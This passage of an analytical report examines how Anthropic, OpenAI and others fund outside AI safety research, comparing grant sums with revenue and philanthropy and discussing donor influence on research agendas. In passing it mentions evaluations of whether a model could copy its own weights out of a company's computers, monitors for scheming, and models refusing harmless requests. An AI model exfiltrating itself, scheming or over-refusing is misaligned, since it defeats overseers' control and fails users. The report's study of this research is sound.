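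The security argument is also much weaker for some subjects than for others. It strongly supports vetting people who test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it hardly justifies suspending someone who studies political bias, false claims or copied artwork, since the main thing that research could harm is the company's reputation. For those subjects, a developer could offer the full technical safe harbour at little risk to the public.

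Many researchers have avoided the problem by working on models with downloadable weights. Longpre and colleagues found that much red-teaming in 2024 used Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could run it on their own computers without fear of losing an account. But a weakness in an open model may not exist in Claude or ChatGPT, so someone still has to test the models the public uses.

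## Company calls for research on chosen problems: evaluations, mental health and policy

Researchers who receive API credits design their own studies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also issued narrower calls, in which the company chooses a problem and outsiders compete for funding to work on it. These problems have included how to test a model for dangerous abilities and how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress.

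| Call | Announced sum | Size of a grant | Who chooses | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model evaluations, July 2024 | None | Not stated | Anthropic's staff | None named |
| OpenAI, AI and mental health, December 2025 | Up to $2 million | $5,000 to $100,000 | OpenAI's "internal researchers and experts" | Notified, but not named |
| OpenAI, economic and social policy, April 2026 | $1 million in cash, up to $1 million in API credits | Up to $100,000 | Not stated | 14, all named |
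| Anthropic, economic policy, June 2026 | $200 million | Mostly $5 million to $30 million | Not stated | None named |
| Anthropic, users' wellbeing, 2026 | $5 million | Not stated | Not stated | None named in the call |

### Paying outsiders to write tests

Anthropic made the first of these calls on 1 July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024). In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, Anthropic wrote that demand for good safety tests was outpacing supply. It first listed tests for its AI Safety Levels, which determine how much protection a model needs under Anthropic's safety policy. These tests would check, for example, whether a model could attack computer networks as well as a sophisticated hacking group, help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, do the work of an AI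 research engineer, or copy its own weights out of the company's computers.

Other items were more about how capable the models are. Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students, tests in more languages, and tools that let experts write tests without coding. BigDATAwire (2024) concluded that Anthropic mainly wanted to show that its models were the best in the industry, and SiliconANGLE took a similar view. That explanation fits the science questions but not the rest of the list, because testing whether a model can help build a chemical weapon does little to promote the company.

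The advice to applicants was specific. Anthropic preferred tests with 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to tests with 100, though it also valued small tests of high quality. One advantage of a large test is statistical. If a model gets about half of *n* independent questions right, the margin of error on its score, at 95% confidence, is roughly

0.98/√n

which is about 10 percentage points for 100 questions, 3 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000. With 100 questions, a tester can't reliably tell a model that scores 48% from one that scores 54%.

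Anthropic also wanted tests on which a high score would convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. It acknowledged that such tests were rare. Usually, when a model did well, experts decided that a high score on that version of the test wasn't enough to worry them. This is a weakness, because a developer that decides what a score means after the test can always ask for a harder one. It would be better to agree beforehand what score would lead to stronger safeguards.

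In its call, Anthropic offered "a range of funding options" but gave no total and named no recipients or finished tests. There is no good public evidence of which evaluations resulted. Some probably exist, and their authors may have thanked Anthropic in their papers, but without a list from the company, outsiders can't tell how much it spent or whether any test produced an unwelcome result. The AI Safety Fund, which paid for similar work, has at least published its number of grants and the total for each round.

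The call covered building tests but didn't promise that outsiders could run them on unreleased models. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, included model access for external evaluators and "verifiable model auditing" in its call for work on evaluations. Anthropic has since given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. This access is probably more useful than another benchmark as an outside check on a company.

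### OpenAI's mental health grants

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, including risks and benefits. Applicants had until 19 December. According to OpenAI (2025), the money comes from the company, not the OpenAI Foundation, and applicants needed a research affiliation or significant experience with mental health.

OpenAI suggested nine topics, including how people express distress in different cultures, whether a model's safeguards still work when someone uses slang, and how a chatbot should talk to a teenager or a grieving person. It wanted papers, datasets, scoring guides and sample conversations that could inform its own safety work and the wider field.

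In a January update to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI reported more than 1,000 entries and wrote that it had notified the winners, but it didn't name them or say how many there were. If it awarded the full $2 million in grants of $5,000 to $100,000, it funded between 20 and 400 projects, or about 2% to 40% of entries. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results from the grants.

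OpenAI announced the call a week after its lawyers had argued in court that the company was not to blame for the suicide of a California teenager, as Matias and Epps (2025) point out in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*. Over the previous year, people had accused OpenAI and other AI companies of contributing to numerous deaths and psychotic episodes. Matias and Epps, who study AI and developmental psychology, add that the science can't yet show whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

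It is unclear from the dates alone why OpenAI acted. A company in court has reason both to look responsible and to find out what is going wrong, and OpenAI had already published research on how people use ChatGPT for emotional support.

Matias and Epps call the programme "grantwashing", by which they mean that a company spends a trivial amount on research that can't succeed because it withholds what researchers need. They compare the maximum grant of $100,000 with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant in 2024, $642,918. OpenAI's $2 million would have paid for three projects of that size.

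How much this comparison matters depends on the work. $100,000 is enough for a team to collect and label examples of slang, but not to follow hundreds of patients for several years. Matias and Epps make a good point that OpenAI's budget suits questions about how a chatbot should phrase its replies, but is too small for most serious attempts to find out whether using a chatbot makes people ill. They go too far when they write that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results.

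Their objection about data is stronger. To learn whether heavy ChatGPT use comes before a decline in mental health, a researcher needs to know how often a person used it, what they talked about, and what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI has records of the first two, but the call doesn't offer them. A grantee can ask volunteers for their chat histories, but people in the worst condition are probably the least likely to volunteer. Matias and Epps argue that OpenAI could design an access programme that protects privacy, without waiting for European regulators to decide whether it must.

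In their own research, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take money from it. Even a well-run study could therefore lose access to some of the people who know most about the harm if the company funds it. OpenAI could have reduced such suspicion by naming the recipients and promising not to interfere with their papers. It made that kind of promise for its grants on children and AI, but the terms of the mental health grants don't contain one.

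### Anthropic's call on wellbeing

The closest comparison is Anthropic's $5 million programme on users' wellbeing, which has a first deadline of 21 September. Anthropic offers money, access to its models and technical support to people who build tests of how models treat users. It promises that grantees will work "fully independently" and requires them to publish their tests as open source so that any developer can use them.

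Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks for tests that measure two opposite mistakes, harmful replies and excessive refusals. Suppose a test has 50 conversations in which the user is in danger and 50 harmless ones about diets or sadness. A model that refused all 100 would get a perfect score if the test counted only harmful replies, even though it failed the 50 users with ordinary questions. Measuring both mistakes is good science, and it also suits a company that loses customers when its model refuses too much.

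Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct cases for long conversations and at least 1,000 for single replies. It wants researchers to check automated scoring against human experts and, where possible, to compare simulated users with real ones. Outsiders will find the second comparison hard because the call doesn't offer grantees any of Anthropic's records of how people talk to Claude. Anthropic also warns against using the API to test a risk that arises in a consumer chatbot, so grantees will need enough access to the product they are studying.

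### Fourteen policy projects

In April 2026 OpenAI published economic and social policy ideas and offered grants to people who would build on them (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). More than 400 people and organisations responded, and on 17 August OpenAI named 14 winning projects. They share $1 million in cash (about $71,000 each on average) and up to $1 million in API credits. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes every project but doesn't give the individual amounts or identify who chose the winners. The projects last six months, and the teams will report their results in 2027.

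The recipients come from across the political spectrum, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. The conservative American Enterprise Institute is working with the liberal Urban Institute on how AI could disrupt employment. The Progressive Policy Institute is designing benefits that follow a worker from job to job, including "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. Other recipients include a public hospital in São Paulo, which will test software for organising patients' records.

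Only three of the 14 projects are clearly about AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and work out who should respond to them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is studying how countries could legally share information about AI and biological risks, and the Council on Strategic Risks will train national security professionals in AI safety. If these three grants are of average size, they total about $214,000 in cash.

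### Why funding think tanks is different

If a laboratory reports that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, another team can repeat the test and compare results. A think tank's conclusions are harder to check this way. If economists estimate that a tax on AI would raise $10 billion a year and slow its adoption by a tenth, other economists can dispute both numbers. But whether the money is worth the delay is a political judgement, which a donor can influence without anyone falsifying a figure.

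OpenAI also has a more direct interest in this research. The Tax Foundation will compare ways to tax an economy that relies heavily on AI, and OpenAI could end up paying some of those taxes. The Abundance Institute will study how US states can expand their electricity supply for data centres, which OpenAI needs. Governments may read this work, which OpenAI helped pay for, when they write rules for the company. OpenAI published the awards under the heading "Global Affairs", and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, commented on them to the press.

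Funding both conservatives and progressives makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of favouring a party, and the recipients can criticise each other's work. But a company that only wanted political allies in Washington would also fund both sides. OpenAI could gain influence through its contacts with people whom politicians consult, even if none of the 14 reports is favourable to it.

OpenAI's application page, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), invited disagreement by telling applicants to identify which of the company's proposals they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". A critic could win a grant, but only by working on OpenAI's ideas. Someone with a completely different plan had a weaker application, however good the plan was. None of the 14 project summaries mentions legal liability for harm that AI causes, or a licence that companies would need before training a powerful model. On the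 other hand, $71,000 is too little to make an institution like AEI dependent on OpenAI, and publishing the recipients' names lets readers take the funding into account.

Anthropic has tied a much larger fund to its own policy ideas. It announced an initial $200 million for economic research and a set of policy proposals on the same day in June 2026, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026). The money is for studying ways to soften AI's effects on jobs and incomes, so it doesn't count as safety research funding. The proposals also included a government power to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a risk of catastrophe, but none of the fund's five priorities covers that idea.

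Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund replaced a programme of small grants. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic's economists would choose 20 to 50 projects and give each up to $50,000. The company found it hard to manage many small grants at once. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), it set a minimum grant of $1 million and a usual range of $5 million to $30 million, which would allow roughly 7 to 40 projects. Individuals can't apply in their own right. Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page lists the priorities but no grantees.

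One advantage of the larger grants is that Anthropic has less influence over the results than a donor has over a white paper. Anthropic wants to pay for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a benefit or a training course, and for large pilots, such as rapidly expanding job programmes across a state as a "fire drill" for mass unemployment. If people in the programme do no better than those outside it, that counts against the idea regardless of who proposed it, though Anthropic still chooses which ideas get a trial.

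### What a list of topics can show

None of the five calls advertises access to records of how people use the company's products, and none explicitly asks outsiders to examine the company's own decisions, for example whether it has released a model against the advice of its safety staff. One possible explanation for these gaps is that the companies would rather not know what such research would find.

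The gaps are weak evidence of bad faith. An omission suggests it only if an honest company would have been less likely to make the same choice, and even a well-meaning company would hesitate to hand over its users' most private conversations. It might also prefer that a few vetted evaluators examine its decisions, rather than whoever wins a grant competition. The lists also aren't strict limits, since OpenAI told mental health researchers that they could propose other topics, and Anthropic did the same for its economic fund.

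The rejected proposals would be better evidence. If OpenAI received 50 strong applications to study whether ChatGPT worsens delusions and funded none of them, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation. A refusal to share data after researchers had offered a safe way to handle them would also be stronger evidence than a topic's absence from a call for proposals. In 2019, Meta gave six scientists $50,000 grants to study Instagram and wellbeing. The topics of those grants could not have revealed the damaging evidence, which came from a court ruling. Matias and Epps recount that the court found Meta's leaders had pressed its internal researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability.

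Matias and Epps argue that such programmes do harm whether or not OpenAI's leaders intend it. Company calls can also steer what researchers study without any bad intentions. A psychologist who spends six months writing a guide to how chatbots should talk about grief has six months less to study whether chatbots leave grieving people worse off.

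## How large the sums are beside company revenue and philanthropic funding

Developers have announced tens of millions of dollars for outside safety research since 2023, but they have published almost nothing about how much researchers have received. The sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue, and by 2026 they were also small compared with what philanthropists give. How much this matters depends partly on whether the field is short of money or of people.

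### What the programmes add up to

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced another joint fund in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, offering up to $10 million for research on the risks of interactions among large numbers of AI agents. Individual grants go up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, $1 million. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund. The announcement gives only the total, so Google's share could be most of the money or very little.

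| Programme | Announced sum | Awarded sum | Disbursed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | $1 million | $1 million | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 | $1 million in cash or credits, plus $10 million in credits in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10 million, later $12 million | Slightly over $9.2 million | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million | Unknown (50 grants) | Unknown |
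| Anthropic, model evaluations, 2024 | No total | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, from 2025 | No total | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | Over £27 million, of which OpenAI £5.6 million | Over £27 million, by the institute's account | Unknown |
| OpenAI, mental health, 2025 | Up to $2 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | No total | Unknown | Unknown |
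| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, users' wellbeing, 2026 | $5 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant, no total | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, AI and children, 2026 | $2 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, API credits for researchers | Usually up to $1,000 per project, no total | Unknown | Unknown |

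The table leaves out money for other purposes, such as Anthropic's $200 million for economic research and OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defence.

None of the larger programmes in the table has published how much it has paid out. The nearest thing to a payment record is the Frontier Model Forum's statement that the AI Safety Fund "has distributed two rounds of grants", which gives no dates or amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small charitable fund that supported many individual safety researchers, has published more detail. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who ran it, reported that they had recommended $6.29 million in the eleven months to March 2024 and paid out $5.36 million, or 85%. OpenAI could also publish what it has paid, since a fund of that size was able to.

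The announced sums in the second column total about $89 million, with the £27 million converted at the rate OpenAI used for its own gift. Only about $17.5 million of this comes from an individual developer and isn't described as credits: OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, $1 million for Democratic Inputs, and $2 million each for mental health and children, plus Anthropic's $5 million for wellbeing. The rest is credits, public money, philanthropic money, or joint money not broken down by donor. The developers' total, excluding the fellowships, is therefore somewhere between the two figures.

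Schmidt's money is the easiest to count twice. He or his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, the Superalignment Fast Grants, the Alignment Project and the Cooperative AI Foundation's fund. Anyone who counts these four as company programmes and Schmidt Sciences as philanthropy includes the same dollars in both totals. Jaan Tallinn's money can be counted twice in a similar way, because he gave to the AI Safety Fund and also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The philanthropic funds overlap with each other too. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave the Long-Term Future Fund two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit.

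### Hours of revenue

AI companies usually report revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $1.67 billion in a month has a run rate of about $20 billion, even if it earned much less than that over the past twelve months. The date of the figure matters when a company is growing fast. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Dividing a 2024 grant by 2025 revenue would make the grant's share of revenue look less than a third of what it was.

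For OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project in February 2026, the closest figure is the $20 billion:

$7.5 million / $20 billion = 0.0375%

0.0375% × 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 3.3 hours

The amount OpenAI gave therefore equals a little over three hours of its revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives Anthropic's run rate at the end of July 2026, based on one unnamed source. The fellowship figure below is the estimate for three cohorts of 50.

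| Programme | Revenue used | Share | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, $10 million, awarded in 2024 | OpenAI, $6 billion | 0.17% | 15 hours |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, $7.5 million, February 2026 | OpenAI, $20 billion | 0.04% | 3.3 hours |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, about $19 million for 2026 | Anthropic, $65 billion | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |
| Anthropic's wellbeing programme, $5 million, 2026 | Anthropic, $65 billion | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
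| AI Safety Fund, $10 million, October 2023 | Its four corporate donors, over $500 billion | 0.002% | 10 minutes |

The AI Safety Fund's ratio is so low because Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, reported combined revenue of more than $500 billion for their 2023 financial years. OpenAI and Anthropic were still too small to change the total much. The fund's $10 million equals about ten minutes of that revenue, but even this overstates what the companies gave, because philanthropists supplied part of the money. However, most of the revenue came from advertising, office software and cloud computing, so the fund would look larger beside revenue from frontier AI alone.

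OpenAI's largest safety grants have shrunk relative to its revenue. The Superalignment grants were 0.17% of its annualised revenue, or 0.08% if Schmidt paid half, and the Alignment Project gift was 0.04%. These figures each cover one programme rather than everything OpenAI gave that year. In 2026 OpenAI also paid for a fellowship of unknown size and announced its research on children, but it would have needed to give about $33 million in early 2026 to match the 0.17% of two years earlier.

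Revenue is a convenient comparison but not a very good one, because it doesn't show a company's profit or its research budget. A company with $20 billion in revenue can still lose money after paying for computing power and salaries, and its investors then fund the grants. The most useful comparison would be with what each company spends on its own safety research. If OpenAI spent $100 million a year on that, $7.5 million for outsiders would be a respectable addition, but if it spent $2 billion, the same sum would be negligible. Developers don't normally publish this figure, so outsiders use revenue instead.

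Valuation is an even worse basis for comparison. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, a report on the Alignment Project, Quinn points to OpenAI's expected valuation of $850 billion and calls the fund's £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development. The arithmetic is right, but a valuation is what investors think a company's shares are worth, not money it can spend. Much of the £27 million also isn't the companies' money.

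### Developers with no traceable grants

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) can help identify developers that give nothing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the latest edition in July. The index compares nine companies on 37 indicators, including "Supporting External Safety Research".

The institute found neither a dedicated grant programme for outside safety research nor a mentoring scheme at six of the nine: Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It did find other kinds of support for outside researchers at all of these except xAI. Meta discloses giving API credits to researchers, and it let external evaluators test versions of its Muse Spark model before release. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish the weights of models, so anyone can study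 how those models work internally. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The Oxford group with a Superalignment grant did its main experiments on DeepSeek's models, so its work drew on a company with no grant programme as well as on OpenAI's money.

Google DeepMind's entry doesn't belong in any total until Google confirms it. The institute credits the company with an "AI Safety Research Fund" that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. If this is right, Google DeepMind might give outside researchers more in one year than the AI Safety Fund has awarded since 2023. The institute's source, though, is a third-party directory of grants, not Google. Another directory, Granted AI, removed its listing for the fund because it couldn't confirm it against an official source. Grant directories are weak evidence in either direction, but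 a fund of this size should have left a call for proposals, a list of winners or at least some acknowledgments from recipients.

The index treats external support as one of four indicators of "existential safety", alongside a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of its own models, and its published safety research. Seven reviewers gave each company a single letter grade for the whole area. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Reviewers could weigh the four indicators however they liked. Their grading scale describes strategies and safeguards but not support for outsiders, so a company could double its grants without changing its grade.

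The reviewers also saw incomplete evidence. For OpenAI, the institute lists the $7.5 million gift and the $1,000 credits but omits the Superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund, the mental health call and the Safety Fellowship, all of which OpenAI had announced before the 3 June cut-off. The index is therefore better for finding companies with no programme than for ranking those that have one. It doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon, whose traceable support goes mainly through joint funds.

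### What philanthropists gave in the same years

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of the philanthropic funders considered here. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. The August commitments averaged about $11 million a day, more than the AI Safety Fund awarded in its first two rounds combined.

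These figures are commitments rather than payments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research organisation Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than four times the total funding of the Alignment Project.

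The other funders are much smaller:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money on the advice of a panel. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, it allocated $34.3 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated $20 million to $40 million across all causes.
- The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. EA Funds, the organisation behind it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million in seed money and is looking for more.
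- Schmidt Sciences is hard to place, because the joint funds it supports publish combined totals. Its part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's $10 million is unknown, like its part of the others.

Company grants used to be a larger part of the field's funding. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient gave $46 million for technical AI safety alone in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. In 2024, the Superalignment grants and the AI Safety Fund's first round were together worth up to $14 million, or 30% of Coefficient's total. In 2025, the AI Safety Fund's second round was worth about 3% of Coefficient's total. OpenAI's gift of February 2026 is less than 1% of the $1 billion Coefficient expected to commit that year, though the $1 billion covers more than technical research. Including fellowships would raise the companies' share somewhat, but not enough to reverse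 the decline.

Much larger sums may be on the way, some of them from the developers' own success. The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 commitments total $1 billion across all its causes, more than 100 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every cause, not only AI safety, and depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares.

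### Is the field short of money or people?

A company's defender could reply that the gifts shouldn't be compared with revenue, because AI safety is a small field and the number of capable people limits how much money it can use. On this view, $7.5 million is a large gift if it pays for work that would not otherwise happen, and giving ten times as much might achieve little more.

Small grants can pay for useful research. The Long-Term Future Fund's payments averaged about $38,000, so $7.5 million would have covered nearly 200 of them. One $1,500 grant paid for rented processors and led to a published benchmark that tests whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The fund also gave the researcher Logan Smith $40,000 every six months. He and his colleagues found a way to identify interpretable features inside a language model. Anthropic later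 published similar research, which received much more attention. A senior figure in the field told the fund's managers that Anthropic's version was far more valuable, and the managers weren't sure who was right.

If the field were short only of people, though, funders would have trouble finding enough good applicants. Acceptance rates suggest the opposite.

| Programme | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
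|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2024 | 2,700 | 50 | 1.9% |
| MATS, recent cohorts | Not given | About 100 fellows per cohort | 4% to 7% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Over 100 | 11 | Below 11% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–24 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% |

These acceptance rates are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the rejected proposals were surely bad and the same people apply to several funds. Someone who applies to four funds that each accept 10% of proposals has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting at least one grant, if the decisions are independent. The important question is how good the best rejected proposals were, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

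Two philanthropic funds have given better evidence that a lack of money limited their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for a grant several times when it ran short of money, until about September 2023, and lowered it again once donations recovered. Its managers had published examples of projects they would narrowly reject, and after the recovery they told donors to read the same list as projects they would narrowly accept. The projects were no better than before, but the fund had more money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond the $34.9 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected from Tallinn, in the hope that other donors would pay for them. The fund's twelve advisers liked more projects than the expected money could cover.

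The more recent evidence is mixed. According to Berger's letter, Coefficient saw funding and talent as the main bottlenecks in technical safety in early 2025. In its later post, after sharply increasing its giving, Coefficient wrote that there were "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" and that its own staff time was its main constraint, though it expects to keep turning down good proposals. EA Funds is betting that the field has too few organisations to use the money it expects to arrive. These are the funders' own impressions, and a funder that has just tripled its budget will notice a shortage of people sooner than a rejected applicant would.

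The most likely explanation is that the field has plenty of beginners but too few people who can lead them. MATS turns away at least 93% of its applicants, while people who can supervise ten newcomers, or judge which of 800 proposals deserve money, are much harder to find. Short fellowships and $1,000 in credits help beginners most. They may produce more leaders over several years, but they do little about the shortage until then.

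The limits on money and people are also linked, because money hires people. Coefficient encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for staff, and Berger writes that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. At the $350,000 to $500,000 a year that Anthropic pays its research residents, OpenAI's $7.5 million would employ 15 to 21 people for one year, which is a useful team but far short of 200 grants. The developers' own hiring causes part of the talent shortage, and Coefficient thinks many of their employees could do more good by leaving to start their own projects.

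## Whether donors shape who is funded and what is studied

Companies now supply only a small share of the money for AI safety research, but a donor can influence a field without paying for all of it. A grant can change what the recipient works on, and so can the hope of getting one. There is good evidence that this has happened in medicine and in tobacco research. There is much less evidence about AI safety grants, partly because developers publish little about which applicants they rejected and what terms the recipients accepted.

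### Four routes of influence

A donor can influence research by choosing the recipients, setting the topics, or controlling what gets published. Researchers can also censor themselves because they want another grant, even if the donor does nothing. Different evidence is needed to show each kind of influence.

| Route | How it works | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing recipients | The donor prefers applicants who seem unlikely to embarrass it | Rejected proposals with reviewers' scores, to see whether critics lose to weaker applicants |
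| Setting topics | The call leaves out questions the donor would rather avoid | A comparison of topics in funded and other work, and early drafts of the call |
| Controlling publication | The donor delays or blocks a paper, or limits the data in it | Grant agreements, and a list of all funded projects to check against the published papers |
| Self-censorship | A researcher drops a question or softens a conclusion to keep the donor happy | Anonymous interviews, or an experiment that changes the donor's name on the same call |

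Most evidence of whether donors shape research is in the donors' files or known only to the researchers. Tobacco is the exception, because lawsuits opened the companies' files. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts the history of the Council for Tobacco Research, which the cigarette companies set up to fund independent scientists. In 1986 the council boasted that it had spent over $130 million and that this had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists advised the council, but lawyers usually controlled the money, and the lawyers refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They preferred to pay for basic research on cancer or studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

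Much of that research was good, and someone who had read all 2,600 papers might have found nothing wrong with any of them, because the bias was in which proposals got money. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that outsiders can examine how the companies did this only because millions of pages of internal documents are public. There is no comparable archive for AI developers.

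### The funding effect in medicine

Researchers without internal documents compare studies that industry funded with studies it didn't. This method suits medicine well because most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to combine statistically. The best-known summary comes from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Its 2017 review covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and its results were broadly similar to those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier Cochrane review of 48 papers, which found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms, and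 more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives a sense of the size of such effects, with figures for 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of the 106 where industry shared the cost with others (80%), an odds ratio of 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4).

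The 92% rate of good results is only 1.15 times the 80% rate. The odds ratio is much higher, at 2.9, because it compares 279:24 with 85:21. Both groups had some industry money, so the comparison doesn't show how fully independent trials would have turned out. A list of the most cited trials also probably contains more successes than a random sample would.

Some of the gap may be innocent, because a company that pays for a large trial has usually seen promising results already, so its drugs should succeed fairly often. But *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reports that the bias remains after researchers control for other weaknesses in the methods. Even in a technically sound trial, the sponsor can choose a question that favors its product. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded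 trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons can show that a competitor's drug is better. Sponsors can also leave bad results unpublished, which *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists among the likely causes of the funding effect.

The size of the effect varies. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found only 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded research, and research on grains accounted for most of the difference.

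### How industry money moves an agenda

An effect on research agendas is harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate what scientists would otherwise have studied. In 2018 Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review of industry's influence on research agendas. Such reviews map existing studies, so they don't normally produce a single effect size. *The 'snowball effect'*, a paper on alcohol-industry funding early in a researcher's career, cites Fabbri and colleagues for the finding that industry money can move entire fields towards commercially useful topics and away from those that serve public health.

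Fabbri and colleagues also looked at projects sponsored by food companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of these projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of poor health and 10% with highly processed food. One would expect this from companies that sell processed food, but the percentages would be more informative if compared with those for publicly funded research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls such work "distraction science". The research can be honest and even important, since exercise affects health, but it draws attention away from the sponsor's product.

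*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some studies find university research drifting towards private needs, while others find no significant drift. Many of these studies rely on surveys or interviews, and researchers may not notice what has influenced them. The same problem affects *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views. Some of these researchers believe that the industry funds only certain kinds of question, but the review warns that these are opinions rather than measurements.

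### What carries over to AI safety

The Cochrane method would be difficult to apply to AI safety grants. A drug trial has a fairly clear outcome, which is whether the drug beats the comparison, but a theorem about weak supervisors or a monitor for scheming can't be judged by such a standard. Even for tests of a donor's model, it can be hard to say which result the donor would prefer, since Anthropic, for example, has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous.

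There are also too few studies to detect such a difference reliably. If company-funded evaluations favoured the donor 92% of the time and other evaluations 80%, as with the two groups of trials, a comparison would need about 130 comparable studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The AI Safety Fund has made 23 grants in total, on several different subjects.

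Another team can repeat a test of a publicly sold AI model in days, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and needs new patients. False results about a public model are therefore riskier for a donor's reputation. But a developer could flatter its model by choosing an easy benchmark or a weak rival, much as drug companies compare a drug with a placebo, and a team that repeated the test would get the same flattering result.

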